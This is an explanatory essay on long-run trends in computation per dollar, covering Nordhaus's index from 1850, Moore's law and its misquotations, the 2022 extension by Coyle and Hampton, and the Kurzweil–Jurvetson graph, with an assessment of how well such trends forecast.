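# Long-Run Computing Trends and Their Value for Forecasting

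## What long-run computing graphs show and how to read them

Long-run computing graphs plot how much computation a dollar could buy each year, from nineteenth-century mechanical calculators to present-day AI chips. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a series that starts in 1850. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson extended a curve that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. Jurvetson's graph shows computation per dollar rising by a factor of 10^21 over 128 years.

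Jurvetson writes that it is hard to find "even five-year trends with any predictive value" in the technology industry. He considers the trend in this graph an exception, since computation per dollar has followed it for more than a century, and he advises businesses to plan on another 20 years of it.

That advice rests on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that computation per dollar grew at a regular rate, and that this regularity doesn't come from the choice of machines to plot. The second is that a person who knows the curve up to today can use it to predict the next five or twenty years. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. For example, a child's height climbs steadily for fifteen years, but extending that line to age forty would greatly overestimate the person's height.

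### What the vertical axis measures

The graphs show price-performance, which is how much of a technology's output one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. For computers, the unit is usually computations per second per dollar. Modern series often count floating-point operations, a standard kind of arithmetic on non-whole numbers, and write the speed as FLOP/s.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts graphics processors, the chips behind much of current AI. It counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure. It also uses theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision, although AI training typically runs at lower precision, which is faster. It excludes gains from better software.

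Researchers also disagree about what counts as an operation. In *What Next?* (1999), the computer scientist Jim Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which gives a higher score to machines that handle longer numbers. A choice like this matters more over a century than over a decade, because the machines at the two ends of the graph do such different work.

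### Logarithmic scales and growth rates

On an ordinary scale, a series that grows by a factor of 10^21 looks like a flat line with a spike at the end, so the graphs use a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps up multiply the quantity by the same factor. Each tick on Jurvetson's vertical axis is a factor of 100. A straight line on this scale means a constant percentage growth rate, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains. This growth is exponential, so its doubling time (how long the quantity takes to double) stays fixed.

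The same growth rate can be expressed in several units. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), gives the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter as 2.5 times a year, a doubling every 9 months, and 0.40 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Another unit is the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity, which here is ln 2.5, or 0.92. A quantity that doubles every year has a logarithmic rate of ln 2, or 0.693, so dividing 0.693 by any logarithmic rate gives the doubling time in years.

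For slow growth, the logarithmic rate and the ordinary percentage are nearly equal, so 3% a year is a logarithmic rate of 0.0296. For fast growth they differ widely. Growth by a factor of 2.5 a year is 150% in ordinary terms but has a logarithmic rate of 0.916. Logarithmic rates are useful because they average correctly. If a quantity doubles one year and halves the next, the percentages are +100 and −50, which average to +25, even though the quantity is back where it started. The logarithmic rates are +0.693 and −0.693, which average to zero.

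In super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises, so doubling times shrink and the line bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Ordinary exponential growth is easy to mistake for it because it also curves upward on a linear scale. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a preprint on the pace of AI progress, states that growth is super-exponential only if the growth rate relative to the current level increases, and that rising acceleration is not enough.

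A logarithmic scale also makes large events look small. In *Keynote Transcript* (1997), a talk to developers, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore showed a graph of semiconductor industry revenue on which the slump of 1985 is a minor dip. He said Intel lost a third of its workforce in that slump. The effect is stronger on a graph that spans 21 factors of ten. If the graph is printed 21 centimetres tall, each factor of ten takes up one centimetre, and a machine with twice the price-performance of its neighbour sits three millimetres higher. If progress stopped completely for the last five years shown, the final point would be about eight millimetres below the trend line. A reader could easily mistake that for scatter, but a company that had planned on the trend would get less than a sixth of the computing it expected for its money.

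### Records and breaks

Jurvetson plots a record series of only the machines that beat everything before them, and he acknowledges that thousands of others would fall below the line. This is the right choice for showing the most computation a dollar could buy. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also defines long-term improvement by record-breaking points for a whole technology, ignoring individual companies and product generations. It argues that such series show constant yearly rates over the long run. On that view, the S-shaped curves that people often find in technology data are short segments of a noisy exponential.

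The drawback of a record series is that it can't go down. When progress stalls, the chart shows only a gap between records, and a line drawn across the gap makes progress look steady. The record may also be unlike the typical product. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi examined a chart that Moore published in 1979 and found that most of the Intel chips on it had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit shown by the trend line.

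A trend break is a lasting change in a series' growth rate, to either faster or slower growth, and it looks like a kink on a logarithmic scale. In *Keynote Transcript* (2003), a talk to chip engineers, Moore noted with surprise that new generations of chip manufacturing had begun to arrive every two years instead of the historical three. *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), a set of slides by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy, shows the time between generations lengthening again.

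### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Many readers know graphs like Jurvetson's as "Moore's law", and Jurvetson uses that name himself. Moore's own statements were about a different quantity.

The first is in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which Moore wrote while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, so the cost per component falls. Past some point, though, more of the finished chips are defective, and the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components per chip. He observed that this number had grown by roughly a factor of two per year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, though he called the longer term "a bit more uncertain". At that rate, it would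 reach 65,000 by 1975.

The line behind this prediction went through just five data points, according to the Computer History Museum, and the result depended heavily on its slope. Tuomi reads Moore's cost curves as showing that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965. If that fivefold growth every three years had continued for a decade, chips would have had about 11,000 components in 1975, a sixth of the number Moore predicted. Either slope was a defensible reading of the evidence he had.

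A forecaster fixes a line at some date and tests it against later points, whereas someone fitting a line chooses it after seeing all the points, so it naturally passes close to them. Moore's 1965 line was a forecast, and it did well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that the complexity of chips had approximately doubled every year since their introduction.

Tuomi disputes that Moore's 1965 forecast succeeded. Moore's newest example was a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which he plotted at about 32,000 components but treated as 64,000 in his calculations. He had also switched from the cheapest chips to the most complex ones without saying so. Tuomi concludes that the law "never was valid". That seems too harsh for the 1965 forecast. Even on the lowest count, the number of components doubled about eight times in ten years, compared with the ten doublings Moore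 predicted.

The 1975 paper is more useful for forecasting because Moore separated the causes of the trend before extending it. Since 1959, chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640. The number of components per chip had grown by a factor of around 65,000, so the remaining factor of about 100 had to come from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less space. He thought this could contribute at most another factor of four, and once it ran out he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. That is roughly consistent with the growth from area and density alone, since a factor of 640 in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years.

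The new slope was about right, but the break came earlier than Moore expected. He recalled in 2003 that he had thought yearly doubling would continue for another five years because of a new type of memory chip then in the laboratory. That memory suffered from errors and never succeeded, and the rate dropped almost at once. Over five years, doubling every year gives a factor of 32, while doubling every two years gives a factor of 5.7. A forecaster with inside knowledge and the right slope could therefore be nearly six times too high after five years just by getting the date of the break wrong.

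Neither paper mentions a doubling every 18 months. "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years," Moore told the engineers in 2003. He credited the figure to an Intel colleague. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) identifies the colleague as David House. House was talking about computer performance, which he expected to improve faster than transistor counts. Tuomi reports that people later applied the 18 months to transistor counts in the 1980s, then to processor power, and during the 1990s to computing power at a fixed cost, which is close to what Jurvetson plots.

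| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 41% | 32-fold |
| House | Processor performance | 18 months | 59% | 102-fold |

The confusion over doubling times also appeared in physics journals. *More on Moore's Law* (Brenner, 2001) points out that the line in a published graph of Intel processors doubled every 26 months, while the caption gave a rate equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Over ten years, the first rate produces growth by a factor of about 25, and the second by a factor of about 100.

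Moore's 1965 article does imply 18 months in one place, where he expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, or halve about every 18 months. But that forecast covered only five years and was about the cost of components rather than the cost of computation.

In an interview with Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore called his trend in one respect a self-fulfilling prophecy. He said companies knew they had to keep up with the trend to compete, so they spent what it took, helped by shared industry roadmaps. If he was right, the past regularity was real but depended on companies continuing that spending. Hennessy's slides put the end of the international roadmap about ten years ago, with the comment "too hard!"

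### Seventy doublings in 128 years

Jurvetson's headline figure is a 10^21-fold increase over 128 years. Since 10^21 is about 2^69.8, that is roughly 70 doublings, or one every 1.8 years on average. This equals growth of 46% a year, or a logarithmic rate of 0.38.

Even a large error in the early data would change this historical average only slightly. If the price or speed of the earliest machine were wrong by a factor of a thousand, in the direction that exaggerates progress, correcting it would remove ten doublings and lengthen the average doubling time from 1.8 years to 2.1. We can therefore conclude that computing has become enormously cheaper at a rapid average rate without precise data on nineteenth-century calculators.

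The same insensitivity makes the average a poor guide to the next five years. Here are three invented histories, each with 70 doublings in 128 years:

| History | Doubling time at the end | Next five years, if that last rate holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth throughout | 1.8 years | 6.6-fold |
| A doubling every 7 years for 70 years, then 60 doublings in 58 years | 11.6 months | 36-fold |
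| A doubling every 1.6 years for 108 years, then every 8 years for 20 years | 8 years | 1.5-fold |

Someone who knew only the two endpoints could not tell these histories apart, yet their five-year predictions differ by a factor of more than 20. The second history is also plausible. Gray's *What Next?* described price-performance since 1890 as three successive curves, doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Those rates average about one doubling every three years over the whole period to 1999. Extrapolating that average would have predicted about threefold growth in computing per dollar over the next five years, while extrapolating the most recent curve would have predicted 32-fold growth.

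A forecast that uses the latest rate instead of the average can still be wrong, because the trend can break right after the last data point, as Moore found. The long average, meanwhile, barely changes after a recent break. If computation per dollar had not improved at all in the last five of the 128 years, the average doubling time would have risen only from 1.83 years to 1.91.

Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, which happens to be close to the 128-year average of 46%, though Epoch AI counts operations differently. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Five years of growth at the low end would give a 4.7-fold gain, and at the high end a 12.6-fold gain. That range covers only the uncertainty in measuring the recent rate, not the chance that the rate changes.

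## Nordhaus's cost of computation since 1850

Around 2000, economists were debating how far computers had created a "new economy". William Nordhaus wanted to compare recent progress in computing with earlier periods, so he estimated the cost of computation back to when clerks did it by hand. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices from seven technological stages: hand calculation, mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

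No single test can rank all of these. An adding machine can't play chess, and few people buy a laptop for how fast it adds two numbers. So Nordhaus built a spliced index, one long series made by joining several measures at the dates where they overlap.

### One scale for clerks and computers

One unit of computing power on Nordhaus's scale is that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. The VAX 11/780, which the industry long used as a reference, has about 150 million units.

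For machines before about 1944, Nordhaus relied on addition time, because almost every commercial machine did nothing but add. If a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed that its user multiplied by repeated addition. To make these machines comparable with later ones, he used a formula by the computer scientist Hans Moravec, which estimates how much information a machine delivers per second:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

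The denominator is the average time per operation, in a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. The numerator is a rough count of the information involved in each operation. Word length is the number of bits in the numbers the machine handles, and memory is also measured in bits. Doubling memory adds only one to the numerator, because memory enters through a logarithm, while halving both the addition and multiplication times doubles the score.

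Hand calculation illustrates the formula. The average time is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or 16.1 seconds. A five-digit number takes about 16.6 bits, half of which is 8.3. Nordhaus assigns the clerk 3.32 bits of memory, enough for one decimal digit, and the logarithm of that is 1.7. With these values the numerator is 16.0, and dividing it by 16.1 gives a score of almost exactly one.

For computers from the 1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also had an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation:

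computing power = 10⁶ × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

Knight had a better empirical basis than Moravec. In *The Progress of Computing*, a draft of the same study, Nordhaus (2002) explains that Knight recorded the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM machines. The draft also takes the square root of everything after the 10⁶, whereas the 2007 article prints the formula without the root. A machine with 100 times the memory that takes a hundredth of the time scores 100 times higher with the root and 10,000 times higher without it.

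Later machines have ratings in millions of instructions per second, and from 1984 they have scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers time. The main benchmark is the SPEC suite, whose 2000 edition included chess, word processing and quantum chromodynamics. Nordhaus concedes that families probably don't run some of these at home. Ideally, the index would weight each task by its economic importance, but nobody recorded what people used computers for during the 150 years it covers, or what each use was worth to them.

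### What a second of computing costs

Nordhaus estimated what each machine would cost to rent. He assumed a real interest rate of 10% a year, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Under these assumptions, a $1,000 computer has a capital cost of $200 a year, or about 0.003 cents for each of its 7.2 million seconds of use. He added operating costs because they were a substantial part of the total for many computers.

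These assumptions hardly affect the trend, though they look crude. For example, changing every machine's yearly capital charge from 20% of its price to 15% or 30% would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The growth rate would change only if interest or depreciation rates changed over time.

Treating cost as rent probably also explains a discrepancy in an earlier version. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that the vertical axis of Nordhaus's 2001 graph differs from other sources, including Moravec, by around seven orders of magnitude, and suggests that the axis is mislabeled. AI Impacts also republished the data in its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, which warns users about the discrepancy, which the group had not had time to investigate.

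The 2002 draft assumes 20% depreciation, so the yearly capital charge is 30% of the purchase price. Dividing that charge by 7.2 million seconds makes the cost of one second of use equal to the purchase price divided by 24 million, a gap of 7.4 orders of magnitude. For the draft's representative 1960 machine, the price of $1.29 million divided by the machine's speed is also about 24 million times the cost that Nordhaus lists. If this explanation is right, the growth rates are unaffected, but someone who reads the axis as a purchase price would be off by almost 40 years of progress at the average rate since 1945.

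### Evidence from before 1940

The early part of the series is based on very few machines. Nordhaus and his research assistant Eric Weese found data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of the same machine's performance can differ by a factor of three.

Some of the evidence is also unusual. One source for the speed of hand calculation is a 1909 book by the Burroughs Adding Machine Company, in which a clerk needs nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Burroughs sold the machine, so it had a reason to choose a flattering comparison. Evidence for the abacus includes a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120 seconds.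 The champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone using pencil and paper. Yet the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10% above hand calculation, so the user's skill mattered more than most improvements in machinery at the time.

Errors of this size matter because prices changed so little before the war. In 2006 dollars, a million units of computing power for one second cost $458 by hand, or 278 hours of a clerk's time. The median machine of 1900–1939 did the same work for $92, a fivefold improvement. If that ratio were wrong by a factor of three, the true improvement could be anywhere from 1.7-fold to 15-fold. We can be confident that progress before 1940 was slow by later standards, but we can't infer much more from the data.

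### Testing the joins

A spliced index can drift because small errors at each join compound. Nordhaus checked for this with a test of simple arithmetic. Ray Fair ran a program on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer that performed a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Nordhaus used these times and Moravec's formula to calculate that the Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person with a pencil. The spliced index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹.

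This is close, although the published figures don't quite reproduce it. With 32-bit words and a gigabyte of memory, the printed timings and formula give about 1.6 × 10¹¹, so Nordhaus may have used a value he doesn't report. Even a threefold error would change the average growth rate since 1944 by less than two percentage points a year.

A bigger limitation is that the test compares only the two ends of the chain. If the index rose too slowly in one decade and too fast in the next, the ends could still agree. Nordhaus has some evidence about the middle, since his index grew at nearly the same rate as addition speed among machines from 1900 to 1978. The evidence is weaker after 1978, when the modern benchmarks enter the index.

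These benchmarks give different growth rates. Nordhaus and Weese took 30 personal computers sold between December 1998 and November 1999 and compared their scores on two test suites. Performance per dollar rose 38% a year on SYSmark98 and 24% on WorldBench. Nordhaus and Weese asked the tests' publishers about the discrepancies and got no explanation. Eleven months is too short to estimate either rate well, but a longer comparison also showed a gap. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 52% a year on WorldBench and 62% in Nordhaus's index, both as logarithmic rates. Growth was very fast on both measures, but a forecaster has to choose between a ten-year gain of about 180 times on WorldBench and 490 times in Nordhaus's index.

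### Official price indexes

The disagreement with official statistics is far larger. Government statisticians often use hedonic methods, which estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a product to separate changes in quality from changes in price. Nordhaus's article reports the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate of how fast real prices of computers and related equipment fell in 1969–2004, but gives it as 23% a year in the text and 18.7% in a table. Nordhaus's index falls by 50.7% a year over nearly the same period. Even with the 23% figure, the difference compounds over 35 years to a factor of about 16,000.

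Nordhaus gives two explanations for why official computer price indexes fell more slowly than his measure. First, the indexes track components and features such as memory, and the versions he examined did not measure how fast a computer performs a task. Second, computers had come to do much more than compute. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. The rest paid for things like the hard drive, ports, software and case, whose prices were probably falling more slowly.

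Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* makes a similar point about older machines. Cost per operation covers the processor and memory, but storage and input-output equipment made up most of the cost of some systems. The blog post cites a hedonic index by the economist Robert Gordon, in which the quality-adjusted price of mainframes fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983. At Nordhaus's rates, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 90,000 over the same years. The figures can both be right, because a company that bought a mainframe to run its payroll also needed tape drives and printers. A forecast based on Nordhaus's curve therefore applies only to arithmetic, and overstates how quickly a complete system gets cheaper.

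### The growth rate in each decade

The price of computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Relative to wages, which rose over the period, it fell by a factor of 73 trillion. The 7.1 trillion-fold fall is equivalent to a logarithmic rate of 19% a year, or a doubling of price-performance every 3.7 years. This doubling time is twice the average on Jurvetson's graph, partly because Nordhaus's series starts with nearly a century of very little progress.

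A statistical test for a change in trend gave 1944 as the most likely date, although the data can't distinguish it from nearby years. Nordhaus links the change to the move from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Progress has been fast since then, through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

The average since the break is well established. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) used 107 devices and found growth of 55% a year since 1940. His 2002 draft used 187 devices and found about 49%. His 2007 article used 253 and found a logarithmic rate of 45% a year since 1945, equivalent to ordinary annual growth of 57%. AI Impacts compared several datasets for instructions per second per dollar and found a tenfold gain every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s in each, although the datasets share some sources. For floating-point operations, the tenfold gain took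 7.7 years.

The rate varied widely around this average from decade to decade. Nordhaus measured this variation by fitting a line whose slope can change in 1945 and every ten years afterwards. The table below gives his rates and the gains they imply. The last column shows how well a ten-year forecast would have done by extending the previous period's rate.

| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic) | Time for price-performance to double | Gain over ten years | Forecast using the previous rate |
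| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years | 1.06-fold | – |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 91-fold | 86 times too low |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 70-fold | 1.3 times too high |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 38-fold | 1.9 times too high |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 9-fold | 4.3 times too high |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 11 months | 1,700-fold | 190 times too low |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 440-fold | 3.9 times too high |

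Some of these differences may be noise, but the changes in 1945 and 1985 are far too large for that. The slowdown in 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the data can't confirm the smaller changes in 1955, 1965 and 1995 at all. When Nordhaus compared the median machines of each decade instead, the slowdown began earlier, in the 1960s. He could not establish its timing or cause.

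### A ten-year forecast from 1985

Before 1985, price-performance had been growing at a logarithmic rate of 21.6% a year. Extrapolating that rate would have predicted that a dollar would buy about 9 times as much computation in 1995 as in 1985 (e^2.16 ≈ 8.7). The logarithmic growth rate after 1985 was 74.3% a year, which amounts to a gain of about 1,700 times over ten years (e^7.43).

Using more history would not have made the forecast accurate. The average rate from 1945 to 1985 was 36%, which projects a 38-fold gain. The average from 1850 to 1985 was 11%, which projects a threefold gain, the worst of the three forecasts. A forecaster would have needed to know that growth was about to speed up, and nothing in the price series up to 1985 suggested this. If anything, growth in each of the previous three decades had been a little slower than in the one before.

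The exact size of this miss is uncertain for two reasons. Nordhaus estimated all the rates together from data up to 2006, so a forecaster in 1985 would have had data on fewer machines and reached a somewhat different estimate. The index also switches to new benchmarks at about the same time as the acceleration, starting with Dhrystone in 1984, so part of the jump could come from the change of measure.

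Most of it probably does not. Gray's three curves also speed up in 1985, to a doubling every year. AI Impacts reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s followed by an acceleration, though they used John McCallum's collection of data on machines, which Nordhaus also drew on in 2007. Even if price-performance had grown only a tenth as much as Nordhaus estimates, the forecast from 1985 would still have been about 19 times too low.

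### Coyle and Hampton's extension to 2022

In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus assumed that growth of 80% a year would continue. He put the computing capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second and predicted that a machine with that capacity would cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. In 2007 he was more reserved about the future but wrote that the record "shows no slackening of innovation in the fundamental computational processes".

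Later data show a marked slowdown that began at about that time. Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the series to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a University of Cambridge working paper. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain weak productivity growth in many countries since the mid-2000s.

They used three editions of the SPEC benchmark, from 2000, 2006 and 2017. Each edition has tests with integers (whole numbers) and tests with floating-point numbers, and both kinds produce a speed score and a rate score. The speed score measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and the rate score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. The two scores have diverged because modern processors contain many cores (separate processing units), which help with many tasks at once but often not with a single task.

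To join the 2006 and 2017 editions of SPEC, Coyle and Hampton looked for computers with scores on both. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 integer speed test and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so they multiplied every 2017 score on that test by 83/9.86. The whole join therefore depends on one machine. The organisation behind SPEC warns that no universal formula converts one edition's scores to another's.

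They then matched the scores to launch prices from enthusiast websites and archived web pages, and used Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use. Their prices are for processors alone, whereas Nordhaus's are for whole computers, so the two series aren't strictly comparable. They allowed the trend's slope to change in 2005 and 2015, choosing 2005 because chipmakers had recently reached the point where they could no longer fit more transistors on a chip without using more power.

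Coyle and Hampton report their rates in base-10 logarithms, which makes them look much smaller than Nordhaus's. The table converts them to natural logarithms, so 69.3% again means doubling every year. The last row covers graphics processors (GPUs).

| Yearly fall in the cost of computation | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integer, many tasks (rate) | 58.6% | 25.2% | 11.8% |
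| Integer, one task (speed) | 25.4% | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| Floating point, many tasks (rate) | 59.8% | 24.0% | 9.6% |
| Floating point, one task (speed) | 35.6% | 19.2% | −14.0% (cost rose) |
| Average of the four | 44.9% | 20.7% | 3.2% |
| GPUs, floating point | – | 32.8% (from 2006) | 18.8% |

The rate scores for 2000–05 are close to Nordhaus's 60.8% for 1995–2006, which suggests the two series fit together reasonably well. After that, growth slows on every measure. At the average rate for 2015–22, price-performance would take more than 21 years to double.

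That average probably understates progress, because one benchmark, the floating-point speed test, pulls it down. Without that test, the average would be 9.0%. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and scientific computing, and later the pandemic chip shortages, may have raised the price of processors that do well on it. Their performance figures fit this explanation, since floating-point speed kept improving by about 13% a year after 2015. But they had matching prices for only 208 of the 4,902 processors with scores on this test, so the apparent rise in cost may partly reflect which processors had prices available.

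The estimates also depend on the dates at which the trend line can bend. As a check, Coyle and Hampton moved these dates to 2006, 2013 and 2017. The average decline was then 29% a year up to 2013, roughly zero from 2013 to 2017, and 15% a year from 2017 to 2022. With the same data, extending the most recent rate for ten years gives a 1.4-fold gain using the original dates and a 4.3-fold gain using the new ones.

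This also affects when the slowdown appears to have begun. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which matters for their argument that computing did not cause the productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s. Their main results don't support that timing well, since the average rate more than halves after 2005. The alternative dates support it better, because the rate falls only from 34% to 29% in 2006. The safest reading is that growth was much slower after 2013 than in 2000–05, but that the data leave the start of the slowdown unclear.

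In either case, a forecast made in 2005 would have been too high, whereas one made in 1985 would have been too low. Extending Coyle and Hampton's average rate for 2000–05 gives an 89-fold gain by 2015, but the actual gain on the same measure was 8-fold. Nordhaus's rate of 80% a year implies a gain of about 127,000-fold between 2002 and 2022, but the fastest of the four benchmarks improved about 160-fold.

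### What GPUs and cloud computing change

One could object that ordinary processors are no longer the right thing to measure. GPUs perform many calculations at once, and since about 2010 they have taken over much of the work in machine learning. A series that tracks the cheapest computation available would therefore switch to GPUs, just as earlier series switched from vacuum tubes to transistors.

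Using Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of GPU computation fell faster than that of ordinary processors, but that the decline slowed after 2015, from 32.8% a year to 18.8%. AI Impacts had found something similar for the cheapest hardware between 2011 and 2017, with a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or 14% to 23% a year. From 2006 to 2022, GPUs improved about 70-fold per dollar, whereas growth of 80% a year would have produced a 12,000-fold gain. Like Our World in Data's chart, these figures leave out the gains from lower precision.

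No data existed on how much of the world's computing ran on each of the two kinds of chip, so Coyle and Hampton combined their costs under three assumptions. If GPUs reached 5% of use by 2022, the combined cost fell by 4% a year after 2015. If they reached 45%, in line with their share of the world's top supercomputers, it fell by 14%. If they reached 50%, on a path of much faster adoption, it fell by 19%.

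The 19% fall in the average of the two series is slightly faster than the fall for GPUs alone because the weights change. As use moves from the series with the higher cost to the one with the lower cost, the average falls even if neither price does. The effect is stronger with the alternative dates. From 2017 to 2022, ordinary processors and GPUs each got cheaper by 14% to 15% a year, while the fast-adoption index fell by 29%. Users who can move their work to GPUs get cheaper computation, but they can make the move only once, so extending the 29% for another decade would assume that they keep finding a cheaper kind of chip to move to.

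Coyle and Hampton tracked the prices of two popular Amazon cloud services, which rent machines by the hour, from 2010 to 2022, adjusting for inflation and hardware performance. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the British market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. A trend line drawn through these prices would therefore project the effect of new competition forward as if it were technical progress.

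## The Kurzweil and Jurvetson graph of computation per dollar

Coyle and Hampton found that the price of computation fell much more slowly after 2005. Jurvetson's graph covers the same years, yet in *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021) he wrote that the computing power $1,000 buys had been doubling every year for 35 years. Much of this disagreement arises because his newest points are for specialised neural network chips, whose arithmetic is less precise and costs less per operation than that of the older machines.

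### How the graph grew

Hans Moravec, whose formula Nordhaus used, published an early graph of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. His fuller graph, in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec 1998), plots 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 by how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy. He reported a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940 and a further millionfold gain by 1980. By the 1990s the pace was a thousandfold per decade, or a doubling every year. His page links to the underlying numbers, so readers can check individual machines.

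The early figures depend heavily on the choice of machines. Nordhaus's median machine of 1900–1939 was only five times cheaper to use than a clerk with a pencil. Moravec's thousandfold gain measures the progress of calculators by 1940, while Nordhaus's figure is for a typical machine from the whole period.

Ray Kurzweil's version of the graph appeared in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the points as 49 "famous calculators and computers", with prices in constant dollars. Kurzweil found that computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He extended the curve through the twenty-first century and marked when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain and, later, of all human brains combined.

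Kurzweil repeated the graph in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and extended it to 2010 in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber tried to check the 2012 version in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, but couldn't find Kurzweil's data sources or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. They built their own inflation-adjusted series from an academic data set and hardware websites, and it also showed exponential growth. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) is easier to check because an appendix lists the sources for its chart.

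Jurvetson posted Kurzweil's graph online in 2009 and has updated it several times. In *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), the seven newest points were all Nvidia GPUs, after 30 years dominated by ordinary processors. The 2021 update added Tesla's D1 chip and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). These are application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one kind of work, here neural networks. In 2023 he added Nvidia's A100 and H100. The 2024 version ends with a prediction for 2026.

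Jurvetson's posts show the graph without a table of speeds and prices, which makes mistakes hard to spot. A reader of the 2016 version noticed that a machine from 2008 appeared at about 2004, which would be a 16-fold error on a curve that doubles every year. Jurvetson first replied that the historical points lined up. He later found that parts of the graph had scaled unevenly when he stretched it to fit a slide, and he replaced it.

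The total improvement Jurvetson reported also changed between versions, from 10^19 in 2021 and 2023 to 10^21 in 2024. Most of this jump must come from rounding or the choice of new points, because chips did not improve a hundredfold in a year. The jump barely changes the long-run average doubling time, but an unexplained factor of 100 is about as large as the improvement expected from the trend over the next 12 years.

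### Machines without a price

The graph starts and ends with machines that nobody could buy. Near the beginning, at about 1898, is the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage began designing in the 1830s and never finished. Jurvetson told a reader that he dates it by later construction work, between 1890 and 1910. At the other end is an analog chip from Mythic, a company in which he has invested. He estimated how the chip would perform if Mythic moved it from an old manufacturing process to a newer one. The 128 years in the graph's title probably run from the first machine to the second, which would include two years that were still in the future when the graph was made.

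Some of the chips in between have no market price either, such as the D1, which Tesla built for its own supercomputer. Jurvetson at first left out Google's TPUs because Google didn't publish their cost or the speed of each chip. He added them after complaints, assuming 180 trillion operations per second. In January 2022 he reported that Google had given him the real numbers and that he had overestimated performance per dollar "by a bit".

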